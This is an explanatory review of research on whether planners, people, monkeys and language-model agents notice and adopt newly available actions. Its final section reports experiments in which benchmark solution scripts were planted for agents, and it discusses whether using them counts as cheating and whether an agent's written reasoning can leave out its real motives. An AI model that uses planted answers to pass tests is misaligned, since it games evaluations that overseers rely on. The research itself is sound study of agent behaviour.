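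Checking whether a plan is optimal requires a record of the alternatives. Fritz and McIlraith use A\*, a search method that extends partial plans one action at a time. It ranks each partial plan by its cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never be too high. The search ends when the plan with the lowest total is complete. Their program then saves the partial plans it didn't pursue and the sequences it found impossible, along with the conditions that would make each one possible and its cost.

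With the delivery robot, the check would go as follows:

1. The planner runs while the lift is switched off. It considers driving to the lobby and riding up, finds the ride impossible, and saves it with its unmet precondition and its cost of 6 minutes. It chooses the ramp, at 10 minutes.
2. The lift starts running. The program compares the actual state with the one it expected and finds one difference.
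3. The conditions attached to the ramp plan don't mention the lift, so the plan is still valid. A program that checks only validity stops here, and the robot drives up the ramp.
4. The program rechecks the saved alternatives that mention the lift. The ride is now possible and 6 is less than 10, so the program calls for a new plan.

The two checks respond differently to the following changes.

| Change | Validity check | Optimality check |
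|---|---|---|
| The ramp closes | Replan | Replan |
| A lift described to the planner starts running | Continue | Replan |
| A lift in another building starts running | Continue | Continue |
| Engineers install a lift that the planner has no description of | Continue | Continue |

In the last case, where an engineer writes a new action description after the robot has made its plan, even the optimality check fails, because Fritz and McIlraith assume that action descriptions don't change during execution. Their program can detect when an action it already has a description for becomes possible, but something else has to start the planner when a new description is added.

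The program can also miss a lift it has a description of if its estimate of the remaining time is wrong. Suppose the designers assumed that the lift would never run and based every estimate on using the ramp. The estimate from the lobby might then be 10 minutes, making the lobby route 11 minutes in total. A\* would choose the ramp without ever examining the lift ride, and none of the saved alternatives would depend on the lift. The estimate has to allow for actions that are impossible now but may become possible, which makes the original search larger.

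### What the optimality check costs

Fritz and McIlraith tested their program mainly on a shopping problem, in which an agent drives between markets to buy goods and take them to a depot. They took nine versions of the problem, made an optimal plan for each, and then changed one thing about the world. They either multiplied a number, such as a price, by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, or switched a fact between true and false. This gave 2,574 test cases.

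| Result after the change | Cases |
|---|---|
| The check confirmed that the plan was still optimal | 1,785 |
| The plan was no longer valid | 105 |
| The check called for replanning, but the old plan was still optimal | 340 |
| The check called for replanning, and the old plan was no longer optimal | 344 |

An agent that replans only after failure would have responded in 105 cases and missed the 344 in which its plan still worked but was no longer the best. The proportions depend on which changes the researchers chose, and in some of the 344 cases the old plan may have become worse rather than an alternative becoming better. Still, failure was a poor signal of when to replan in these cases.

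The check was on average 209 times faster than planning from scratch, and it was slower in only eight cases. It saved most of this time by ignoring whatever the change didn't affect. On average it re-evaluated 1.18% of the preconditions that replanning would have evaluated, and in 545 cases it had nothing to recheck. On a second type of problem, it was about 140 times faster. These figures must be for the check alone, because in far more than eight cases the agent ran the check and then replanned from scratch, which takes longer than just replanning.

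The program also has to store the search tree, which can be large for a hard problem. About half of its signals to replan were false alarms, because it compares the current plan with optimistic estimates for unfinished alternatives. Fritz and McIlraith doubt that a check without false alarms would be any faster than replanning. A planner could instead work out the best action for every possible state in advance, but the work grows exponentially with the number of facts that can vary.

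Fritz and McIlraith applied the same approach to policies for Markov decision processes in *Monitoring Policy Execution* (2007). In *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2009), they handled changes that arrive while the planner is still searching by working out which ones matter and updating the search tree if necessary.

All of this works only if the program finds out what has changed. A robot that never looks into the lobby won't detect that the lift is running. The saved alternatives also help here, because they list the facts that could change the robot's decision. The robot can check whether the lift is running and ignore the corridor lights.

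Looking also takes time. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats whether to look as a separate decision problem, in which the value of an observation depends on the chance that it will change the plan. The paper is about preconditions that may fail, but the same reasoning applies to ones that may start to hold. If a robot needs half a minute to look into the lobby and a running lift would save it 4 minutes, looking is worthwhile for a single trip when the chance that the lift is running is above 12.5%. If the lift would keep running for the robot's next ten trips, any chance above 1.25% is enough.

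Someone watching the robot could run a similar test. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) estimates how far an agent is from a goal at each step, and how much each step helps it reach the states it must pass through on the way. It then infers which steps probably aren't part of an optimal plan. The method could flag each trip our robot makes up the ramp after the lift opens but, like delivery times, it wouldn't show whether discovery or trial had failed.

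### Recognizing opportunities from cheap cues

Research on *opportunistic planning* began with how people plan. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth analysed a record of a person planning a set of errands. Murdock (1997) summarises their model as a set of mental "specialists" that work at different levels of abstraction and communicate through a shared "blackboard". Planning becomes opportunistic because thinking can move up these levels as well as down. For example, someone working out how to get to the post office might notice a chemist next door and rearrange the whole afternoon. *Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth, 1979) describes a computer simulation of this kind of planning.

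The errand model concerns opportunities that a person finds while making a plan, but an agent may also find them while carrying one out. *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment* (Brand and Birnbaum, 1990) describes the skill this takes as noticing when the world meets the conditions for using a plan. The agent must then decide whether to take the opportunity, and it may have little time to work out the consequences.

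Pryor and Collins (1992), in *Reference Features as Guides to Reasoning About Opportunities*, designed PARETO, a system that controls a simulated delivery truck, to make this decision quickly. In their example, the truck is delivering rolls of insulation when it comes across cinder blocks that another customer has ordered. Picking them up could cause many problems, such as scratching the insulation, using up fuel or making the truck late, and checking for all of them could take longer than the opportunity lasts.

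PARETO therefore assumes that two goals don't interfere with each other unless it sees a sign that they do. The signs are *reference features*, simple labels such as "heavy", "fragile" or "urgent" that it can attach to objects, actions and goals. The decision has two stages:

1. PARETO collects the labels of everything involved in its current plan and in the plan for the opportunity. It looks for labels that could cause trouble together, such as a heavy load and a rickety bridge, or a lengthy task and an urgent one. If it finds none, it takes the opportunity.
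2. If it finds such a pair, it analyses only that problem. Here it asks whether the truck will carry the blocks over the bridge, and whether the total weight will exceed the bridge's limit.

The second stage can also include collecting information if it is worth the effort. PARETO does not need to weigh the blocks, for example, if the bridge could hold any load the truck might carry.

The shortcut will sometimes fail because a dangerous combination may have no label. Pryor and Collins accept that PARETO will occasionally make bad plans, and suggest that it could learn new labels from its mistakes. Their paper describes the design but doesn't measure how often PARETO decides well or how much time the labels save. *Opportunity Recognition in Complex Environments* (Pryor, 1996) uses reference features to recognize opportunities in the first place, and reports that PARETO can recognize types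 that other systems can't.

PARETO acts without a failure to prompt it, since it notices the blocks while the insulation delivery is going well. But in the 1992 paper, the opportunities it looks for are chances to achieve a goal it has set aside. A second, stronger bridge on the way to the same customer wouldn't count as an opportunity in this sense, and neither would our lift, because each only offers a better way to achieve a goal the agent is already pursuing.

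### Goals that depend on unknown objects

PARETO already knows that a customer wants cinder blocks, but other robots have to plan for things that may not exist. *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) considers a search-and-rescue robot in a long hallway with rooms on either side. The robot must reach the end of the hallway by a deadline. It should also report any injured people, but neither the robot nor its human commander knows whether there are any.

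Talamadupula and colleagues reject three simpler approaches. A planner that assumes there is nothing beyond what it knows will have to replan often and may make poor plans. The robot can't sense everything before it starts, because it can't tell when it has finished without knowing how many objects there are. Planning for every possible discovery takes too much computation.

They instead let the commander state a goal about objects that nobody has found yet, which they call an *open world quantified goal*. *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* also presents this kind of goal. It specifies what the robot must sense to find such an object and what the robot earns if it succeeds. A door implies a room, and a room may contain an injured person, so each door becomes a possible source of reward. The planner chooses the plan with the highest

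$$\text{net benefit}=\text{rewards of goals achieved}-\text{penalties for goals missed}-\text{costs of actions}.$$

Failing to reach the end of the hallway carries an infinite penalty, so every plan must include reaching it. A goal with a reward but no penalty is a "pure opportunity", which the robot may ignore. Suppose a report adds 50 units and searching a room subtracts 8. The search gains 42 if someone is there and loses 8 if not, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of finding someone is above 16%. Finding the exact best set of rooms is harder, and Talamadupula and colleagues use an approximate method they describe as "optimistic".

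Their planner also treats unexpected events as new information rather than as faults. Each update changes its description of the problem and makes it plan again, even if the old plan still works. A message that the lift is now running would therefore be enough to make our robot switch from the ramp to the lift. Fritz and McIlraith wanted to avoid such frequent replanning, but it is reasonable when updates are rare. The updates can contain new objects, facts, goals and costs, but not new kinds of action, so the planner could use a newly added lift only if it already had a description of riding lifts.

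### Opportunities on long missions

Opportunistic planning suits underwater vehicles because they can work for long periods far from an operator. *Opportunistic Planning in Autonomous Underwater Missions* (Cashmore, Fox and colleagues, 2018) applies it to them. *Opportunistic (Re)planning for Long-Term Deep-Ocean Inspection* (Tosello, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that inspects oil and gas equipment. It plans a mission within its limited resources and changes the plan when it meets problems or opportunities, such as new points to inspect. The robot is in use at a field in Norway.

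More recently, *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) proposes that gliders replan every time they surface, using their latest position and the current conditions. Because it replans regularly, a glider can benefit from a favourable change even if its old route would still have worked. The system has piloted a glider in two long deployments. According to the paper, such methods haven't been widely adopted for long autonomous missions, despite a fairly large body of research.

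These vehicles show that working machines can be built to replan when opportunities arise. However, the opportunities are new places to inspect or better conditions for travel, and the vehicles pursue them with actions they already have. Similarly, a delivery robot that replanned at the start of each shift would plan to use the lift only if its planner had a description of it.

### Filling in missing actions

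Some planners can add descriptions of actions themselves. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* presents COWP, an algorithm for robots in situations their designers didn't foresee. In these situations, a planner can fail to find a plan even though one exists. COWP adds common sense from a large language model to the robot's knowledge of its actions, choosing what to add based on the current task and the robot's skills. For example, if a robot has to serve water and can't find a clean glass, COWP might use the language model to identify a cup as a substitute.

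The algorithm is meant to handle situations that could stop the robot from completing its task. This is a sensible place to start, because the language model could suggest a huge number of actions and most would be useless. But it also means that a robot with a working ramp is unlikely to query the model for a suggestion.

The same problem would arise if a planner handed over to a reinforcement learner only when it found no plan. With the ramp closed, the learner could try commands until one took the robot upstairs in the lift, and the planner could store the result as a new action with its own preconditions, effects and cost. With the ramp open, the planner would always find a plan, so the learner would never start and the robot would not learn to use the lift.

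A planner could estimate whether a missing action is worth looking for even when nothing has failed. It could add an imaginary action to its list, such as getting from the lobby to the upper landing in 5 minutes, and see how much the best plan improves. Here the trip falls from 10 minutes to 6, so with 100 trips left the action would save 400 minutes if it existed. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that it does, up to 20 minutes of searching would be worthwhile, provided the search would show whether the action exists. A building with 100 mapped places has 9,900 such possible shortcuts, but the planner could discard any that wouldn't shorten a regular delivery.

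## Laboratory experiments with people and monkeys

When a person or monkey ignores a new action, researchers have to infer the reason from the subject's choices, whereas an engineer can read a planner's code to find out why a robot ignored the lift. To make that inference, researchers need a task in which familiar actions keep working when a new one becomes available.

### The three-choice novelty task

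The three-choice novelty task is a bandit problem in which the arms are pictures on a screen. Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, gave one version to 28 adults. On each trial, a person had up to two seconds to choose one of three pictures to try to win a point. At the start, one picture won a point 20% of the time, one 50% and one 80%, and people could find out which was which only by choosing them. After 5 to 12 trials, a picture they hadn't seen replaced one of the three. Its chance of winning a point was also 20%, 50% or 80%. The pictures changed position at random, so people had to follow the picture rather than the button.

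The new picture is a newly available action, and the person can see it appear. They can ignore it and keep winning points with the two familiar pictures that remain, though choosing it might win them more.

The task doesn't isolate this response perfectly, because each new picture replaces a familiar one. When it replaces a poor picture, the person can still choose their favourite, just as the robot can still use the ramp beside the lift. When it replaces the favourite, the person has to change habits anyway, and may choose the new picture just to look for a substitute. An average over all replacements mixes these two cases.

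### The optimal solution

Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, worked out how a subject who wants as much reward as possible should play. The subject keeps two counts for each picture $a$: the number of times it has chosen the picture, $C_a$, and the number of times the picture paid off, $R_a$. With the uniform prior from the earlier break-even example, the value of choosing picture $a$ is

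$$Q(a)=\frac{R_a+1}{C_a+2}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,u(s').$$

The first term is the *immediate value*, the chance that choosing the picture brings a reward now. The second is the *future value*, where $s'$ denotes the counts after this choice, $u(s')$ is the most reward the subject can expect from then on, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The *exploration bonus* is the extra future value a picture has over the others. Yadav and colleagues measure it against the average of all three pictures.

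For example, suppose three choices remain, no more pictures will arrive, and the subject doesn't discount future rewards. Picture A has produced a reward on 4 of 7 choices and picture B on 1 of 4. The third picture is new.

| Picture | Immediate value | Future value | Total | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.556 | 1.148 | 1.704 | −0.015 |
| B | 0.333 | 1.111 | 1.444 | −0.052 |
| New | 0.500 | 1.231 | 1.731 | +0.068 |

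If the subject chooses the new picture, it pays off with probability 1/2. If it pays off, its estimated rate rises to 2/3, and the last two choices are worth 1.352. If it doesn't, the subject goes back to A, and the last two choices are worth 1.111. The average of these two values is 1.231. Another success with A would change its estimated rate less, because that estimate already rests on seven earlier choices. The subject should therefore choose the new picture, although A is more likely to pay off on this trial. With two choices left, the new picture and A have exactly the same total, and on the last choice A is better.

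Averbeck's exploration bonus follows from counting future rewards correctly, unlike the novelty bonus that Sutton gave his learner. Averbeck's bonus depends on how many choices remain, as in the earlier break-even calculations.

The full task has no known last trial, and new pictures keep arriving at random. Averbeck models this with a discount factor $\gamma$ and a fixed chance of replacement per trial. At $\gamma=0.95$, a reward about 19 trials away counts roughly a third as much as an immediate one. Raising $\gamma$ increases the exploration bonus, while more frequent replacement reduces it because a good new picture may disappear before the subject can benefit much from it.

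A subject who never tries an alternative may also be playing optimally. In Averbeck's two-picture example with 50 trials, if the first picture keeps producing rewards, the untried one never becomes the better choice.

### When trying new pictures less often pays

The optimal solution assumes that the subject knows how often pictures are replaced. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, simulated agents that expected a replacement on 8% of trials, while the true rate varied from 2% to 20%. At every rate, a patient agent (discount factor 0.99) chose new pictures on their first appearance more often than an impatient agent (discount factor 0.65). The patient agent earned more than the impatient one when the true rate was below about 10%, and less when it was above that.

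Impatience helped only because it offset a false belief about the replacement rate. When the agents' belief was correct, the patient and impatient agents earned about the same. The differences were so small that most simulations used 250,000 trials per run. With 5,000 trials, the impatient agent still had an advantage at a 20% replacement rate, but the patient agent's advantage at 4% was no longer detectable.

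A person who rarely tries new pictures may care little about later rewards. The simulations suggest that the person may instead have learned outside the laboratory that good options don't last, though they don't show how people behave. Burk and Averbeck point out that the two explanations can be mathematically indistinguishable. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to know how long the person expects new options to last.

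### How people respond

Yadav and colleagues used Averbeck's solution to classify their subjects' choices. They counted a choice as exploratory if the chosen picture had a positive exploration bonus and a relatively low immediate value. Exploratory choices fell from 58% just after a new picture appeared to 31% just before the next replacement.

This pattern fits a reward maximiser, but the classification method produces some of it. A picture's exploration bonus falls each time the person chooses it, so someone who liked the new picture at once and chose it on every trial would seem to move from exploration to exploitation without changing their behaviour. The share of choices going to the new picture, split by whether it gave a reward 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, would measure trial and adoption more directly.

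A better test is to change how many choices people have left, as with the robot on its last trip. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) did this with 59 adults in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*. People picked apples from three trees, and larger apples were worth more. They had already seen one or three sample apples from some trees, but none from a new tree. They could pick once in some rounds and six times in others.

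People chose the new tree first more often when they had six picks, which a novelty bonus of fixed size can't explain. In these rounds they tended to get a smaller apple on the first pick but larger apples on average over all six, so exploring early helped. However, each round started with a new set of trees, so people had no long-standing habit for the new tree to interrupt.

### Novelty as a reward in itself

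A new action usually looks unfamiliar and has an uncertain value. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, separated the two with a four-picture version of the task. Before the task, they repeatedly showed people half of the 64 landscape photographs, without any rewards. Both halves then entered the task as new options with the same range of payoff rates. People didn't know the payoff rate of any new option, so they had no more reason to try an unseen photograph than one they recognised.

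Wittmann and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices of 15 adults to estimate the value each person gave a picture before first choosing it, on a scale where a win was worth £1. The average was 41 pence for unfamiliar photographs and 37 pence for familiar ones, so unfamiliarity added about 4 pence even though it carried no information about reward. People varied widely, from preferring familiar photographs to valuing unfamiliar ones about 50% more.

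The 4 pence measures only the effect of an unfamiliar appearance, because the recognised photographs were also newly available actions that people couldn't have chosen earlier. Wittmann and colleagues suggest that the brain uses novelty as an easily computed substitute for uncertainty. This usually works because unfamiliar things tend to be uncertain, but it can lead people to try an old product again because it has new packaging.

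The volunteers made their choices in a brain scanner, which showed where activity followed the model's *prediction errors*, the differences between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. In the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that responds to reward, activity followed both ordinary prediction errors and the part of the error that came from the novelty bonus. The novelty-related activity was stronger in people whose choices showed a larger bonus. Wittmann and colleagues interpret this activity as a dopamine signal that responds to novelty as a kind of reward, but they acknowledge that a scan can't show whether the signal causes the choices.

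Changing dopamine with a drug is a more direct test. Dubois and colleagues gave some volunteers amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors, and others propranolol, which blocks receptors for noradrenaline. Neither drug detectably changed how often people chose the new tree, though propranolol reduced how often they chose a tree they had reason to think was poor. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect of dopamine. Because amisulpride blocks dopamine receptors rather than raising dopamine, the study also doesn't show whether extra dopamine would make people try new options more often.

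### Monkeys and automatically discovered models

Monkeys have also done the three-choice task, and researchers have usually modelled their choices with a single value for each picture. A new picture's value starts with a fixed novelty bonus, and each outcome then moves the value towards the reward the monkey received. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, automated the search for better models. In their system, a language model repeatedly edits short programs that predict the next choice, and a search procedure favours the programs that predict best. A second stage simplifies the resulting programs so that people can read them.

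The best-fitting programs predicted the monkeys' choices better than the handcrafted model did. The typical probability they gave to the choice a monkey made was 0.47 percentage points higher. This was the smallest improvement among the study's five datasets from people and animals, but it was consistent across three separate runs, and the researchers measured it on monkeys whose data the search hadn't used.

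The programs improved on the handcrafted model, and eight of the nine kept novelty separate from reward. For each picture, these eight stored a value for its average reward and a "novelty trace" that started high and faded. The handcrafted model underestimated how often monkeys chose a new picture at first, because its novelty bonus had to fade at the same rate as reward learning. At a learning rate of 0.2, for example, each choice of a picture removes a fifth of its remaining bonus. Making a large bonus disappear after a few choices would require a high learning rate, which would make the model overreact to every win or loss. A separate trace can fade quickly without changing how fast the model learns about rewards.

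This counts against the idea that the brain simply adds novelty to reward. It doesn't directly contradict Wittmann and colleagues' scans, since two signals can affect the same brain area without forming a single value. Kasenberg and colleagues describe their programs as candidate hypotheses, and a good fit doesn't guarantee that a monkey's brain works the same way. They propose looking for a separate novelty signal in brain recordings, or disrupting particular brain areas to see whether the response to novelty changes while learning about rewards stays the same.

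### Inferring the value of a new choice

The models so far give every unfamiliar picture the same initial value. This is reasonable when appearance is unrelated to reward, but outside the laboratory a new action usually resembles old ones. In *It's new, but is it good?*, Stojić, Schulz and colleagues (2020) used options with visible features that predicted their rewards. In their model, a person learns how features relate to reward, estimates a new option's reward from similar options, and accounts for the uncertainty of that estimate.

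Their three preregistered experiments gave strong evidence that people use features in this way, and moderate evidence that uncertainty makes a new option more attractive. The most informative comparison comes from an earlier conference paper, *It is new, but will it be good?*, in which people tended to choose a new option if its features suggested a high reward and avoid it if they suggested a low one. A fixed novelty bonus would make both kinds of option more attractive by the same amount. To test whether uncertainty had an effect, the researchers also offered new options with medium expected rewards and checked whether people preferred those that were less like anything they had tried.

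People can also judge a new option by how others in the same place have turned out. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, asked students to imagine farming on different planets. On some planets most crops tended to succeed, and on others most tended to fail. If $b$ is a planet's average success rate, their model estimates the success rate of crop $i$ as

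$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{R_i+\rho b}{C_i+\rho},$$

where $R_i$ is the number of successes in $C_i$ attempts and $\rho$ measures how similar crops on the same planet are. The model also learns $b$ from experience by averaging over its plausible values. An untried crop has $R_i=C_i=0$, so its estimate is simply $b$. With $\rho=5$, a new crop starts at 0.75 on a planet where three quarters of plantings succeed, and one failure lowers it to 0.625. On a planet where only a quarter succeed, a new crop starts at 0.25, and one success raises it to 0.375.

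In the first experiment, 14 students predicted whether each crop would grow. They learned the result whatever they predicted, so they had no reason to explore. Their predictions for new crops rose with the average success of earlier crops on the planet. They also learned about individual crops, since they picked the better of two crops 68% of the time.

The second experiment is closer to having a lift open beside a ramp, because a familiar option was always available. On every trial, 15 students chose between a reference crop that they knew succeeded half the time and another crop that changed every 9 to 19 trials. They were more likely to choose a new crop the first time it appeared if earlier crops on that planet had done well. In both experiments, Gershman and Niv's model predicted the students' responses better than a model with a fixed novelty bonus.

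The students learned the kind of prior that the mathematical results had to assume. Gershman and Niv review research suggesting that animals do something similar. For example, animals approach new objects less after electric shocks, and wild rats tend to be warier of new objects than laboratory rats are.

### Evidence that separates the accounts

Past rewards don't fully explain the students' choices. Even when earlier crops had succeeded only 20% of the time, the students chose a new crop over the reference crop on more than 40% of first appearances. Gershman and Niv attribute this to an optimistic starting belief. The students could also have liked novelty, or sensibly tried new crops to gain information for later trials. A new crop remained available for 14 trials on average. If one trial could reveal whether it succeeded 75% or 25% of the time, a 7% chance of the higher rate would be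 enough to justify trying it. The experiment didn't vary how long new crops remained available, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

The other studies do more to separate them, because each holds some of the possible causes constant.

| Explanation for trying a new choice | Evidence in favour | What it can't explain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty is attractive in itself | Wittmann and colleagues: people valued unseen pictures more, at equal uncertainty | Why trials depend on features, past rewards and the number of choices left |
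| The result will be useful later | Dubois and colleagues: people tried the new tree more when they had six picks | Why unseen pictures beat equally uncertain ones |
| Similar or neighbouring choices were good | Stojić and colleagues; Gershman and Niv | Why unseen pictures beat equally promising ones |

Most plausibly, people use all three. They start with an estimate based on similar choices, and they value information more when they can use it. An unfamiliar appearance also attracts them in itself, but less strongly. Averbeck's solution includes only the value of information, because it gives every new picture the same prior. A more realistic optimal solution would use a prior learned from features and earlier choices. The novelty effect that Wittmann and colleagues found would still depart slightly from that solution.

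The relative sizes of these influences are uncertain because the samples were small and the studies measured different things, such as money, choice rates and model fit. The influences may also change with age. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that novelty and uncertainty play different roles at different ages.

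### What these tasks leave out

The three-choice task can measure trial, and also adoption if the subject keeps choosing a picture that turns out to be best. It can't measure how well the subject would discover a hidden action, because each new picture appears in plain view. Noticing may still matter when a change is visible, since Stojić and colleagues found that whether people chose a new option depended partly on their attention.

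In some multistep tasks, people have to use moves to reach unfamiliar places. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that people looking for money tended to explore too much, and that novel parts of the environment drew them away even when exploring didn't help. This suggests that people will search for better options even when searching leaves them somewhat worse off. In another multistep task, *Novelty is not surprise* found that novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than optimistic starting values or a preference for uncertain actions. But those people knew that a reward existed and didn't know how to reach it, so their task was closer to a blocked task than to an improvable one.

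The subjects also have good reason to expect new actions. In Wittmann and colleagues' version, about 60 new pictures appeared over 300 trials. A delivery robot that gains access to one new lift a year has far less experience to learn from. People who readily try new pictures after dozens of replacements might overlook the first change in a routine that has been stable for years. Field data on consumers and commuters are better suited to testing this.

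The experimenter also sets the reward and keeps it the same throughout, so none of these tasks shows what people or monkeys would try without a goal. And a bad trial usually means missing only one point or pound. When a mistake could be dangerous, animals can be much more cautious. According to Gershman and Niv's review, some go two or three days without eating when familiar food comes in a new container.

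## Controlled tests of language-model agents

Unlike the picture tasks, tests of language-model agents can measure discovery as well as trial, because a log can record all the text the agent received and every command it issued. If the agent received help text listing a new command but never used that command, the log shows discovery without trial.

### How such an agent learns what it can do

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, carries out any commands in that text and passes the results back to the model. The agent can learn of a new action in four ways:

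- **Tool list.** The scaffold gives the model a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and the inputs it takes. Adding a tool to this list is an announced change.
- **Help text.** Many programs print their available commands on request. A new command is visible to an agent that asks for help, and hidden from one that doesn't.
- **Files.** A directory listing may show a script that the agent can run or a manual that it can read.
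- **Trial.** The agent issues a command and reads the result. If a command that used to fail starts to work without notice, only another attempt will show it.

In most of the tests below, the agent starts each attempt with no record of earlier actions. The actions familiar to it are therefore the ones it learned in training, and it has not yet developed a working routine that trying a new action would interrupt.

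### Planted solutions

Engländer and colleagues planted a complete solution to each task in three benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks. In Terminal-Bench, agents do command-line jobs such as processing data. In SWE-Bench Verified, they fix reported faults in real software. In AppWorld, they do everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as managing emails and calendars. The solution in the first two benchmarks was a script called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was the documented command mentioned earlier, which according to the help text "returns the complete solution to this task".

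The agents made ten attempts at each task. The researchers counted a discovery if the solution's name or description appeared in the text the agent received, and an interaction if any of the agent's commands referred to the solution. If $c$ of $n$ attempts count, they estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would count as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and average this over tasks. An agent that used the solution in two of ten attempts would score 20% for a single attempt and 78% for five.

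The table gives the single-attempt rates. The last column divides the use rate by the discovery rate.

| Benchmark | Model | Found | Used | Used, if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 37% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 79% | 50% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A Reasoning | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 17% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53% | 6% | 11% |
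| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A Reasoning | 94% | 15% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A Reasoning | 91% | 6% | 7% |

The version of Command A Reasoning in the table had extra training on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The rates may not hold for stronger models released since, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

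Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents usually ignore the solutions they discover, even under the best conditions. This is true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench it is true only of gpt-oss-120b. The other two models used the solution in nearly two thirds of the attempts in which they found it.

The benchmarks include tasks gpt-oss-120b could already do, where the planted solution script would mainly have saved work, and tasks where its familiar actions would fail. On the second kind, it may not have known those actions would fail when the script's file name appeared. Planting solutions raised its success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

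### Why agents leave the solution unused

An agent might leave a planted solution alone because using it would be cheating. A low rate of use would then show restraint rather than a lack of curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues tested the related idea that agents suspect a trap. For attempts in which the agent never used the solution, they had GLM-4.7 check the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery for signs of suspicion, and it found none. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning omitted the solution in 50% of these attempts, mentioned it without a plan to use it in 45%, and stated a preference for the agent's own approach in 5%. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning of both gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 omitted the solution in more than 96% of them.

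The classification had no category for "using this would be cheating". A judge would probably have counted such cases as a preference for the agent's own approach, which was also rare. So agents seldom gave this reason. But a model's written reasoning may omit some of the reasons for its choice, and training could have taught it to ignore answer files without comment.

The renamed files are better evidence on whether agents avoid solutions because of concern about cheating. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of attempts when the file was called "solution.sh" and in 37.5% when it was called "README.md". An agent can't tell that a README contains the answer until it opens the file, so concern about cheating can't explain why it leaves the file closed. AppWorld, where the help text openly describes what the command does and agents used it least, had no such variant. Giving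 the command a more modest description, such as "suggests a plan for this task", would test whether the wording discourages agents from using it.

Agents can use the solution if someone points it out. When instructed to run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of attempts and succeeded in 82%. But an instruction to use the file also gives permission to use it, so this result doesn't show whether agents otherwise leave the file unused through inattention or because they doubt they are allowed to use it. In another condition, the researchers waited until the agent first saw the file and then asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use rose from 37% to 53%. That question doesn't grant permission, so at least some of the gap is probably due to inattention, although an agent could also have taken the question as a hint.

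Measuring use by matching text in commands can undercount or overcount it. The method would miss a command that prints every file in the directory, which reveals the solution without naming it, but would count a command that deletes "solution.sh". It also counts reading the script and rejecting it the same as running it, so a recorded interaction doesn't necessarily mean the agent tried the script. These errors could shift the Terminal-Bench figures somewhat, but they can hardly explain the gap in AppWorld, where an agent would normally have to type the command's name to use it.

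For files, then, inattention is the more likely explanation. For AppWorld's openly labelled command, the evidence doesn't rule out restraint.

An opportunity can also make an agent less successful. In a harder variant, the solution was encrypted and a file explained how to decrypt it. The agent interacted with the solution in about 20% of attempts, and its success rate was 37.9%, lower than when no solution was available. Decryption may have taken effort that the agent needed for the task.

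### What changes the rate of use

Engländer and colleagues varied how long gpt-oss-120b reasoned before acting. On Terminal-Bench, its use of the file rose from 11% at the low setting to 28% at medium and 37% at high. This was partly because the model found the file more often, but it also became more likely to use the file once it had found it, with the rate rising from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, use did not exceed 0.5% at any setting.

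Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt, the agent used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of attempts. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29%, and telling it to investigate every file raised it to 37%. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from runs with that last instruction, so the agents passed over a file they had been told to examine. The same prompt gave the best single-attempt success rate on the original benchmark, 44.5% compared with 40.0%.

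Engländer and colleagues report that agents used the solution about twice as often with only the command line as with both the command line and a dedicated file editor, but the effect depended heavily on the scaffold.

| Model and scaffold | Command line only | With editor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% |
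| Command A Reasoning, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The editor also made agents better at the tasks, so more curiosity didn't always go with better performance. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor use it straight away instead of examining their surroundings. Another explanation is that an agent with a better familiar tool has less need for anything else.

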